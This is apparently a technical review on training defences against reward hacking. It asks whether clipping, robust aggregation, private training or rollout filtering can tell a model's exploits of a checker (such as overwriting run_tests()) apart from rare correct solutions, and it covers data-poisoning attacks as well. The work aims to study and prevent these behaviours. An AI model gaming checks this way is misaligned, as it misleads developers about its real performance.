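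With different data and no bucketing, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Their accuracy was still 80% to 90%, presumably because the rare digits were also rare in the test set.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that when one worker's update looks strange, the server can't determine whether the worker is malicious or has valuable, unusual data. They prove that, in the worst case, this ambiguity causes an error that further training can't remove. The same ambiguity arises in reward hacking, because a model's first hack and its first correct solution can both produce unusual gradients. None of these rules removes corruption that stays within the normal variation between gradients from honest workers.

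A model large enough to fit every honest worker's data can avoid the worst case. The honest gradients then shrink towards zero, so corrupted ones stand out late in training. Similarly, under GRPO, a prompt that the model always solves has no gradient. But the prompts that still have large gradients late in training are those the model seldom passes, and a rare pass on one of them could be a hack or a first real solution.

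### What bucketing and mixing repair

Bucketing randomly divides the gradients into small groups and averages each group before applying the robust rule. With buckets of two, a behaviour in 30% of rollouts appears in 51% of buckets, so the median no longer excludes it. Without bucketing, the behaviour would have to appear in about half the rollouts to have the same effect. Bucketing therefore restores some influence to minority behaviours, including hacks. It can also double the share of corrupted inputs, since three hacks in 64 rollouts (4.7%) can affect three of 32 buckets (9.4%).

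*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how the gradients are randomly divided into buckets. For 64 gradients with three corrupted, mixing lowers the $\kappa$ proved for Krum from 6.31 to 2.88.

Mixing would not preserve the gradient of a lone correct solution, though. If that gradient is among the three farthest from each of the others, it is included in no other average and has a weight of only 1/61 in its own. Both repairs help groups of honest workers that overlap with others more than they help a single outlier. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) adds that both repairs require more computation and can lower the breakdown point.

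### Gradient shaping against poisoned examples

Clipping has a longer record against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) wanted a defence that did not depend on knowing the attack. A size filter is appealing against unknown hacks for the same reason. They found that the gradients of poisoned examples tended to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They used the term "gradient shaping" for any defence that reduces these differences, and tested DP-SGD as an example, often with little or no noise.

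Clipping reduced the damage from randomly flipped labels. When there were 40% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, it cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping also helped against attacks that planted a single example to make the model misclassify one chosen item. On a dataset of shopping records, it cut their success rate from 47% to 9%.

Clipping alone did much less against attackers who could plant several examples. They succeeded at least 94% of the time at every limit tested, although the average number of examples they needed rose from about one to five. Clipping limits each example's influence but not the number of examples, so it also does less against a hack that appears in many rollouts. Adding a lot of noise stopped most of the multi-example attacks, but the model lost most of its accuracy.

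DP-SGD failed against the strongest attack on overall accuracy, and tighter clipping made the damage worse. At a limit of 2.0, the relative loss of accuracy rose from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because it relied on thousands of copies of a few examples. Such repetition is more realistic in reinforcement learning, where a successful trick appears repeatedly.

One of their experiments resembles an emergent hack more closely. They put a small white square on 1% of the training images and gave those images a false label. At first these images had much larger gradients than the clean ones. The difference faded as the model learned to associate the square with the label, so a filter would have had to act before then.

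Hacks may not produce the large initial gradients that false labels do. A false label contradicts what a trained model predicts, so its gradient is close to the maximum. But a hack has to be sampled from the model itself, which may have assigned high probability to most of the hack's tokens.

Later work found that the value of limiting outliers depends heavily on how similar the honest data are. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment, centred clipping lost no accuracy on rare digits. However, the method needs a suitable limit, and a loose enough limit gives the plain average. For attacks that change only the labels, the plain average can work better.

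### When plain averaging does better

Yin and colleagues randomly divided images of digits among 40 machines and gave 5% of the machines false labels, replacing each label $y$ with $9-y$. With a plain average, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave one of ten workers the same false labels and varied how the data were divided. When all workers had similar data, the robust rules matched or beat the plain average. When each worker had images of only one class, the plain average was the most accurate, and the trimmed mean failed with neural networks.

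The reason is that a false label can change a gradient by only a limited amount. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned workers, $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest gradient and that average. Leaving out constants, the lasting errors are

$$\text{plain average: } \delta^2 A^2 \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\delta^2 \xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2}$$

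When honest workers differ as much as poisoned ones do, $A$ and $\xi$ are about equal. The trimmed mean's error bound is then 1.6 times that of the plain average if 10% of workers are poisoned, and 25 times if 40% are.

A wrong reward resembles a wrong label because it leaves the response unchanged and affects only the advantages, which are bounded. The tasks in a training batch also differ widely, as in the experiment where averaging did best. These similarities are an argument against using a trimmed mean in reinforcement learning, but they don't mean that averaging prevents hacks. The result concerns the overall error with a fixed share of false labels, while the share of hacks can grow during reinforcement learning. Models trained with standard GRPO, which already averages its rollouts, do learn to hack.

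*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks with no central server, where each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours. When participants' data differ enough, a weighted average can beat robust rules if poisoned participants are more concentrated in some neighbourhoods than in the network as a whole, or if the honest participants are poorly connected.

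Hacks can be rare in a batch but common within a single prompt group. Six hacks in a batch of 64 rollouts make up 9% of the batch, but if five of them are in the same group of eight, hacks make up 63% of that group. Trimming within each group could therefore discard the honest responses where hacking is most common. Ranking rollouts across the whole batch avoids this particular failure.

### Clipping and label noise

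Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping gradients does not in general protect a classifier against wrong labels, although it limits the influence of any one example. In simple linear models, clipping is equivalent to "Huberising" the loss, which means replacing its steepest part with a straight line. An example with a wrong label then still has the maximum permitted influence on the model, however implausible the label is.

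They proposed a partially Huberised loss that limits a different quantity, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted probability. If the model gives the label probability $p$, the loss is

$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p > 1/\tau \\ -\tau p + \log \tau + 1 & \text{if } p \le 1/\tau \end{cases}$$

When the label's probability $p$ is below $1/\tau$, the gradient on its logit has size $\tau p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$, so it shrinks towards zero as the label becomes less plausible. With $\tau = 10$, a label with probability 0.001 has a gradient of 0.01 instead of nearly 1. The replication report *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy, 2021) summarises the original claim as follows: Huberised losses fail under some kinds of label noise, but partially Huberised losses do not.

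*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) instead limits the model's output scores, which caps the loss from any one example. For noise spread evenly over the wrong labels, its guarantee requires the true label to be at least as common as any single wrong one. A loophole differs from this kind of noise because the checker rewards the same wrong behaviour every time.

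A token-level filter based on the partially Huberised loss could favour honest solutions in reinforcement learning, though nobody appears to have tested it against hacks. The trainer would multiply a token's gradient by $\tau p$ whenever the token's probability $p$ was below $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, the earlier hack that depends on one token of probability 0.001 would keep only 1% of that token's gradient. The equally rare honest solution that depends on ten tokens of probability 0.5 would keep all of its gradient, whereas a norm filter would tend to catch this solution before the hack.

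This advantage exists only if hacks depend on a few very unlikely tokens and correct solutions do not. The Qwen Pilot Team's results are a reason for caution, since performance fell when they excluded unlikely tokens from sampling. The filter would also stop working once the hack's deciding token reached a probability of 0.1.

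## What per-sample clipping in private training does to rare examples

Researchers have studied per-sample clipping most closely in private training, where no single example should have much effect on the trained model. A defence against unknown reward hacks needs a similar limit, because a hack may first appear in a single rollout. But clipping also reduces the influence of rare, legitimate examples, and the best measurements of this effect come from private training.

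### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe the standard form of DP-SGD. The trainer picks each training example independently with a small probability, so that a batch contains $B$ examples on average. It clips each example's gradient $g_i$ to norm $C$, sums the results, adds Gaussian noise $z$ and divides by $B$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

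Suppose we remove one example from the batch. The rest of the sum stays the same, and the missing term has a norm of at most $C$, so the averaged gradient changes by at most $C/B$. With $C = 1$ and $B = 64$ this is 0.016, whether the example's original gradient had norm 1 or 1,000. With plain gradient descent, the weights change by at most the learning rate times this amount. (Adam can weaken the limit, as explained earlier.)

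Together, $k$ similar examples can contribute at most $kC/B$ to the average gradient. If half the batch contains the same hack, those examples' combined contribution can be as large as $C/2$.

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$ in any one direction. Over many steps the noise partly cancels, growing with the square root of the number of steps $T$, while repeated pulls in one direction add up in full. If a behaviour appears $k$ times per batch on average, and its gradients all align and have norm $C$ after clipping, then

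$$\frac{\text{total pull}}{\text{total noise in that direction}} = \frac{k\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

A hack that occurs in one of 10,000 rollouts appears about once in 156 batches of 64. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the summed noise over those batches has a standard deviation of $6.2C$ in the hack's direction, while the hack contributes at most $C$. If the hack instead appears in every second batch, it contributes at most $50C$ over 100 batches, and the noise has a standard deviation of $5C$.

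The noise can hide the effect of the first hack, but it is as likely to push the model towards the hack as away from it.

### The guarantee for one record and for many

A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible finished models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

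Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. Let $O$ be the set of models that reward-hack, and suppose that training without a certain record would produce a model in $O$ 0.1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, including the record can raise this to at most 0.74%.

Zhao and colleagues give the standard bound for $k$ records, which replaces $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and $\delta$ with $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. In the example, two records could raise the probability of a hacking model to 5.5%, and three could raise it to 40%. With four, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes such bounds as degrading exponentially with group size. A more careful calculation can give tighter bounds,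 but the guarantee for one record still cannot apply unchanged to thousands.

DP-SGD can therefore block a behaviour that appears in one record, but not a hack that succeeds in thousands of rollouts. Its protection against a single record also depends on a small $\varepsilon$. Private fine-tuning often uses $\varepsilon = 8$, for which $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2,981, so one record could in principle raise the 0.1% to 100%. Clipping without noise still limits each record's influence at each step, but it gives no privacy guarantee.

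### How clipping and noise affect a rare class

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the two effects separately. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits after reducing the number of eights from 5,851 to 500, so a batch of 256 contained two or three. The clipping limit was 1 and the noise had $\sigma = 0.8$.

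The network recognised 97% of eights with neither clipping nor noise. Either one alone reduced this to 93%. With both, accuracy on eights fell to 77%, while accuracy on twos, a common digit, fell only from 99% to 98%.

With noise but no clipping, the gradients for eights were large enough to stand out from the noise. With clipping but no noise, the eights still pushed the network in a consistent direction, so their small effects could add up. With both, clipping reduced the eights' gradients to about the size of the noise. After 60 epochs, the average unclipped gradient for eights still had norm 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. Longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

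Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov averaged the gradients within each class, so these norms don't prove that each eight had a larger gradient than other digits. Gradients cancel less in an average over two or three images than in an average over 25, which may explain some of the difference. A filter on single examples depends on each example's own norm.

Similar losses appeared in other tasks. A privately trained tweet classifier lost much more accuracy on African-American English, with 1,000 training examples, than on Standard American English, with 60,000. On nature photographs, private training hurt accuracy mainly on the smaller classes. But rarity alone does not determine the loss, since both the private and the ordinary model did well on reptiles, which were also relatively rare.

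A private model trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts favoured very common words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that simple texts produced small updates, which avoided clipping and pointed in similar directions. A simple hack that works the same way on many prompts could have the same advantage over a complicated honest solution.

In practice the trainer scales the noise to the clipping limit $C$, so lowering $C$ clips more but adds less noise. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that at a given privacy level, the reduction in noise could keep the accuracy gap from appearing until privacy became stricter. A tighter limit therefore doesn't always harm rare groups more in private training, though it has no such benefit when no noise is added.

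### Clipping changes the direction of the update

*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) traces unequal accuracy to changes in gradient direction, whereas earlier work had linked it to large gradient norms. Clipping large gradients can change the direction of their sum. Suppose 60 ordinary examples each have a gradient of norm 1 in one direction, and four rare examples each have a gradient of norm 12 in a perpendicular direction. The sum has components of 60 and 48, so it points 39° away from the ordinary direction. Clipping each gradient to norm 1 reduces the second component to 4 and the angle to 4°.

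Multiplying all 64 gradients by 1/12 would bring every gradient within the limit without changing the direction of the sum. But the ordinary component would fall from 60 to 5, while the noise stayed the same.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) proposed adjusting each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts it. This requires the trainer to know which group each example belongs to. A trainer could group prompts by subject or difficulty, but can't identify rollouts that use an unknown hack.

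Bounded adaptive clipping, the method in the 2025 paper on disparate impact, instead sets a minimum for the adaptive clipping limit, so the limit can't keep falling as the majority's gradients shrink. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing class.

These repairs restore the influence of rare examples regardless of what the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, they could help a model keep a rare skill, but they could also strengthen a new reward hack.

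### Why accuracy can depend on single examples

The theoretical case for keeping rare examples comes from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Informally, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label, but would probably not have done so without the example in its training data. For an example $(x_i, y_i)$ in dataset $S$, we can measure this as

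$$\text{mem}_i = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h_S$ is the model trained on all of $S$ and $h_{S \setminus i}$ is the model trained without the example. Differential privacy limits this difference directly. If the model would be right 1% of the time without the example, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, it can be right at most 2.7% of the time with it.

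Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary because real data have a long tail of rare and atypical cases. Suppose 1,000 kinds of case each make up 0.01% of the data, or 10% in total. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 370 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and together they will make up about 3.7% of future cases. If nothing else in the data helps with them, a model that can't learn from a single example will fail on most of those cases.

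Some single examples are useless or have wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, explains that these can look the same as useful rare examples if we measure only how strongly each example affects the model's prediction on that same example. Checking whether an example also helps on other cases would separate the two, but it would not exclude a first hack, which may well help the model earn reward on other prompts.

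*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets, and that memorising can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), which builds on Feldman's theory and his later work with Zhang, suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. Blocking one rare example could then make the model worse at those combinations as well as at the case the example describes.

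### Private language models learn what their data repeat

VaultGemma, a Google language model with one billion parameters, is the largest recent test of these ideas. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, with a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$. The guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies of a sequence counted as separate records.

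The developers prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, but found some in every non-private Gemma model they tested. Sinha and McKenna (2025), two of the developers, wrote in Google's announcement that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

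Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 sequences that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.9% for Gemma2-2B. They could not count how often each sequence appeared in VaultGemma's training data because they did not have that data. Still, private training appears to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by only about 30%, while memorisation of randomly sampled text was undetectable.

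Private training also reduced VaultGemma's factual knowledge. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while the non-private Gemma3 1B scored 39.8%. Their scores on SIQA, a test of social common sense, were much closer, at 46.2% and 49.3%. This fits the theory that private training harms the learning of rare facts most, although the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

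Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, invented facts about fictional countries, controlled how often each one appeared, and trained GPT-2, an older language model, on them for 15 epochs. They kept the clipping limit at 1 and varied only the noise, $\sigma$. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it needed 60 appearances per epoch. At $\sigma = 0.7$ or above, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times over the run.

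So clipping by itself did not block a fact that appeared 15 times, while strong noise blocked facts that appeared far more often. That second result seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which repeated pulls soon outweigh the noise. But the calculation considered only one direction. Noise also moves the weights in every other direction and can disrupt the whole model. For $d$ trained parameters, the noise has a norm of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/B$, while the averaged signal can't exceed $C$. Their ratio varies enormously between experiments:

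| Training run | Trained parameters | Average batch size | $\sigma$ | Noise relative to largest possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 431,000 | 256 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| Invented facts, Ramesh and colleagues | about 85 million | 64 | 0.70 | about 100 |
| Mathematics with GRPO, Zhao and colleagues | 4.6 million | 128 prompts | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| *VaultGemma* | 1 billion | 517,989 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

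The figure for invented facts is based on the smallest version of GPT-2. Huge batches let VaultGemma learn common patterns despite the noise, but they do not help it learn a sequence that appears only once.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles, mixed with 20,000 others, and asked it to write about the new topics. For topics in AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with $\varepsilon = 16$, and 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 32.9%. The private models wrote false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. Measurements across the model's layers suggested that clipping did more harm early in fine-tuning, when the gradients were large, and noise did more harm later.

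### Private reinforcement learning still rewards common behaviour

The evidence closest to reward hacking comes from Zhao and colleagues' private version of GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with about 128 prompts per update, eight responses to each prompt and a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 8$. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points on MATH and 3.6 on GSM8K, or 85% and 90% of the gains from ordinary GRPO. When they set every advantage to zero but kept the clipping and noise, accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from the rewards.

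Their results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, show which kinds of behaviour pass through private training most easily. The checker gave a reward only if it could read a single option letter in the required format. Zhao and colleagues later rescored the same responses with a more tolerant reader:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct by the tolerant reader |
|---|---|---|
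| Before training | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| Private GRPO | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without clipping or noise | 77.3% | 77.3% |

Formatting errors lowered the model's score by 20.6 points before training, but by only 0.6 points after 100 private updates. The private model therefore learned the format almost completely, but achieved only 45% of the available improvement in its answers.

DP-SGD did little to stop the model from using the right format. This isn't a hack, but like overwriting `run_tests()`, it is a simple behaviour that helps earn reward on every prompt. The original model already used a readable format in about 64% of its responses, so this result doesn't show how private training would affect a behaviour that starts at one in 10,000.

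Clipping did not reduce average accuracy in these experiments. With the same settings on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 3.3 points with clipping and noise, by 2.3 with clipping alone and by 0.8 with neither. The differences are uncertain, and Zhao and colleagues had chosen the settings for private training. Halving or doubling the clipping limit changed accuracy on MATH by at most 0.3 points. Dang and Edelkamp's robot experiments suggest that clipping would do the most harm on problems the model rarely solved, but Zhao and colleagues did not report separate results for those problems.

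Many other private methods would not restrain a hack, because they protect only the human preferences used to train a reward model. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* is one example. The trainer can then optimise a policy against the private reward model without clipping rollout gradients, so the policy can exploit the reward model's errors as usual. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to non-private training for a method that learns directly from preferences. This is encouraging for privacy, but average benchmark scores don't show what happened to rare behaviours.

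### A policy generates its own data

The digit network's training batches each contained two or three eights throughout, however well it learned them, but a reinforced hack becomes more common in later batches. If the hack spreads from one in 10,000 rollouts to half of them, the limit of $kC/B$ on the hacked rollouts' combined contribution to the gradient rises 5,000-fold.

The same feedback can help a rare skill. If a few successes affect the model despite the clipping, the skill becomes more common and clipping matters less. The accuracy gaps in supervised learning may therefore overstate the lasting damage to such skills. But if a skill's first success has too little effect, the model may never produce enough further successes to learn from, and the gaps may understate the damage.

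GRPO also loosens the limit on one rollout's influence, because removing the only hack in a group sets the failed responses' advantages to zero too. For a group of $G$ responses, the total change can be as large as $GC/B$, so Zhao and colleagues clip each prompt group's gradient as a whole. Their guarantee covers everything that one prompt contributes during training, but not a hack that works on many prompts.

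Feldman's theory also applies less directly to reinforcement learning. A supervised learner may have only one example of a rare case, but a policy may find a rare solution again with extra sampling, so it need not learn everything from one rollout. A low clipping limit can therefore do less harm if the solution is common enough to reappear within the sampling budget.

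## Telling hacks from rare skills, with and without labels

Clipping, trimming and private training all limit the influence of unusual rollouts without checking whether each one is a hack or a first correct solution. Moya and colleagues proved that no rule using only the same gradients can guarantee telling the two apart. A guarantee requires outside information about which rewarded responses are correct, although a small amount can be enough to stop a hack.

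### When hacks gain on correct answers

The proof concerns a checker that accepts or rejects each response and never rejects a correct one. Every response is therefore correct, a hack (accepted but wrong) or rejected. As before, $q$ is the hacked share of accepted responses, and $p$ is now the probability of acceptance. Training maximises $p$, so the reward does not depend on the mix of correct answers and hacks among accepted responses.

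For each group of responses, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. It points in the direction that makes the group more likely fastest. Write $s_G$ for correct responses, $s_H$ for hacks and $s_N$ for rejected ones. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the log-odds $z$ of the hacked share change at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

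The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with $q$ because more common hacks contribute more to the reward gradient. Leakage is positive if the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative, which limits the hacks.

While a hack is rare, $q$ is close to zero and leakage matters most. In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The rate is $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer, so a hack that starts out rarer than the correct answer falls further behind. This offers no protection on a problem the model never solves, because $p_G$ is almost zero.

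Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. Two-thirds of responses were accepted at the start. They varied the initial hacked share, and varied leakage by changing only the features of the rejected responses:

| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness as the reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
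| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rises |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Falls throughout |

The three rows with an initial hacked share of 0.3 have the same hacks and the same correct answers. Whether hacking took over depended on what the failures looked like, and measuring the hacks' own gradients would not have revealed that.

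The same mathematics gives a test for any gradient filter. If the filtered update moves the parameters in direction $d$, the log-odds change at the rate $(s_H - s_G)\cdot d$. Scaling down the whole update shrinks this rate but can't change its sign. Removing or down-weighting individual rollouts can change the sign, for better or worse. To find out which, the trainer would need to calculate $s_H$ and $s_G$, and that requires knowing which accepted responses are hacks.

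### Why gradients alone cannot guarantee the distinction

Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of response, A and B, one correct and the other a hack. Whichever one is the hack, the checker gives the same rewards, so the model's responses, the gradients and the parameter updates are also the same. A rule that suppresses B and spares A therefore does what the developer wants if B is the hack, but if A is the hack, it suppresses the correct response and spares the hack.

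The formal version compares a labelling $c$, which equals 1 for correct responses and 0 for all others, with the swapped labelling $R - c$, where $R$ is the checker's reward. Swapping turns every hack into a correct response and every correct response into a hack. A successful rule must make hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely:

$$\frac{dp_H}{dt} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{dp_G}{dt} \ge 0$$

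Under the swapped labelling, the same rule must achieve

$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{dp_H}{dt} \ge 0$$

No update can do both. The argument applies to any rule that uses only the training record, which Moya and colleagues define broadly as the prompts, responses, rewards, model parameters, probabilities and gradients, along with anything calculated from them.

A norm filter is a rule of this kind. It compares the lengths of the gradients with a limit and returns an update. Replacing the fixed limit with a quantile, ranking each coordinate or measuring distances between gradients doesn't help, because these methods use the same gradients. Random noise doesn't help either, because it contains no information about correctness.

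The argument also rules out a guaranteed alarm for hacks. The training record can be the same whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks, so an alarm based on the record must go off in both cases or in neither. Even a developer who knows that hacks exist can't reliably identify them from the record, because for any accepted response, a classifier based on it has an error rate of at least one half under one of the two labellings (correct or hack).

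Gradient regularisation, which penalises the batch gradient's norm, has the same limitation. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues applied it at four strengths and counted how often an update reduced hacks without reducing correct responses. With one group labelled as hacks, this never happened at strengths 0, 1 and 4, and happened less than 25% of the time at strength 16. With the labels swapped, it always happened at strength 0, happened more than half the time at strength 1, and never happened at strengths 4 and 16. Changing the strength changed which group lost probability, but the right strength couldn't be determined from the training record.

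### What the proof leaves open

The impossibility result is a worst case over every way of dividing accepted responses into correct ones and hacks. Some of these divisions are absurd, such as one where overwriting `run_tests()` is the intended solution and writing a working program is the hack. Anyone who understands the task can rule these out, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the record.

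A filter can therefore still succeed on a task where hacks happen to have larger gradients than correct answers, because a norm limit will hold back the hacks more. A developer who relies on this is assuming something about hacks that they can't confirm from the rewards and gradients. So far, neither the norm comparison by Wang and colleagues nor the earlier token calculations support this assumption.

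The theory also assumes that the checker and the mix of prompts stay fixed. Adding better tests during training supplies new information about correctness, so the result no longer applies in the same way. The assumption of exact gradients and tiny steps matters for the growth condition, because Adam, clipping and sampling noise can all change how quickly hacks spread. It matters less for detecting hacks, because two runs with the same rewards and random choices will be identical under any optimiser, whatever the true labels are.

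### Filtering by how easily the reward could change sign

A rule without labels can work well in practice if it makes a good assumption about errors, and that assumption need not concern size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hacking often begins when a learned reward model gives an advantage the wrong sign, so that training reinforces a bad response. Its method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different.

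The reward model converts each response into a vector of features $h_j$, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score. If $A_j$ is the response's advantage and $\bar h$ is the average feature vector in its group, the smallest change to the final layer's weights that could flip the sign has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The trainer multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a quantile of $\Delta_j$ over the batch. For example, if two responses are both at distance 2 from the group average and have advantages of 1.5 and 0.1, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.75 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first response's advantage falls from 1.5 to 1.3, and the second's falls from 0.1 to −0.1.

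SignCert-PO reduces the weight of a response with a large advantage only if the response's features are also far from those of the rest of its group. A lone hack with a high but wrong score could therefore keep most of its influence. A norm filter does nearly the opposite, because it shrinks the influence of the rollouts with the largest advantages.

On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Ono and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against human-written summaries was 21.0% for Dr. GRPO and 60.0% for SignCert-PO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods performed about the same (66.0% against 66.9%). SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed with or without the method when the penalty was very weak. It also needs a reward model whose weights can be varied,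 so it can't be applied directly to a program that runs tests.

### Deleting and auditing the same flagged rollouts

The value of a size filter depends heavily on what the trainer does with the rollouts it flags. Suppose a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains 20 hacks, 20 examples of a rare skill and 960 ordinary responses. The filter flags 53 rollouts: 18 of the hacks (90%), 16 of the rare-skill examples (80%) and 19 of the ordinary responses (2%).

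The filter is very good at finding unusual rollouts but almost useless for telling hacks from rare skills. A hack is 45 times as likely as an ordinary response to be flagged, but only 1.1 times as likely as a rare skill.

Deleting the flagged rollouts removes most of the hacks, but it also removes 80% of the skill's training signal if its rollouts all contribute equally. Quarantining them and checking each one by hand is much more selective. Of the 53 flagged rollouts, 18 (34%) are hacks, compared with 2% of a random sample, so an auditor would have to read about 900 randomly chosen rollouts to find as many.

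The table shows how many rollouts of each kind reach the update. An auditor with a 10% error rate clears a tenth of the hacks and rejects a tenth of everything else.

| Treatment | Hacks | Rare skills | Others | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 20 | 960 | 0 |
| Delete all flagged rollouts | 2 | 4 | 941 | 0 |
| Audit flagged rollouts, no errors | 2 | 20 | 960 | 53 |
| Audit flagged rollouts, 10% errors | 3.8 | 18.4 | 958.1 | 53 |
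| Audit 53 random rollouts, no errors | 18.9 | 20 | 960 | 53 |

Deletion helps somewhat here because the filter catches slightly more hacks than skills, and the difference adds up over many updates. Suppose the log-odds of each behaviour rise by 0.1 per step without a filter, and that filtering reduces this rise in proportion to the share of the behaviour's rollouts it removes. Without a filter, both behaviours take 39 steps to go from 2% to 50%. With deletion, the skill takes 195 steps and the hack takes 389, so a developer who stopped training between those two points would have a model with the skill and less of the hack.

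But this result depends on an invented difference between 90% and 80%. If the filter caught 16 hacks and 18 skills instead, deletion would give the hack the advantage. Auditing would work almost as well, because 30% of the flagged rollouts would still be hacks. Deletion favours the skill only if hacks have larger gradients than rare skills, whereas auditing works if both have larger gradients than ordinary responses.

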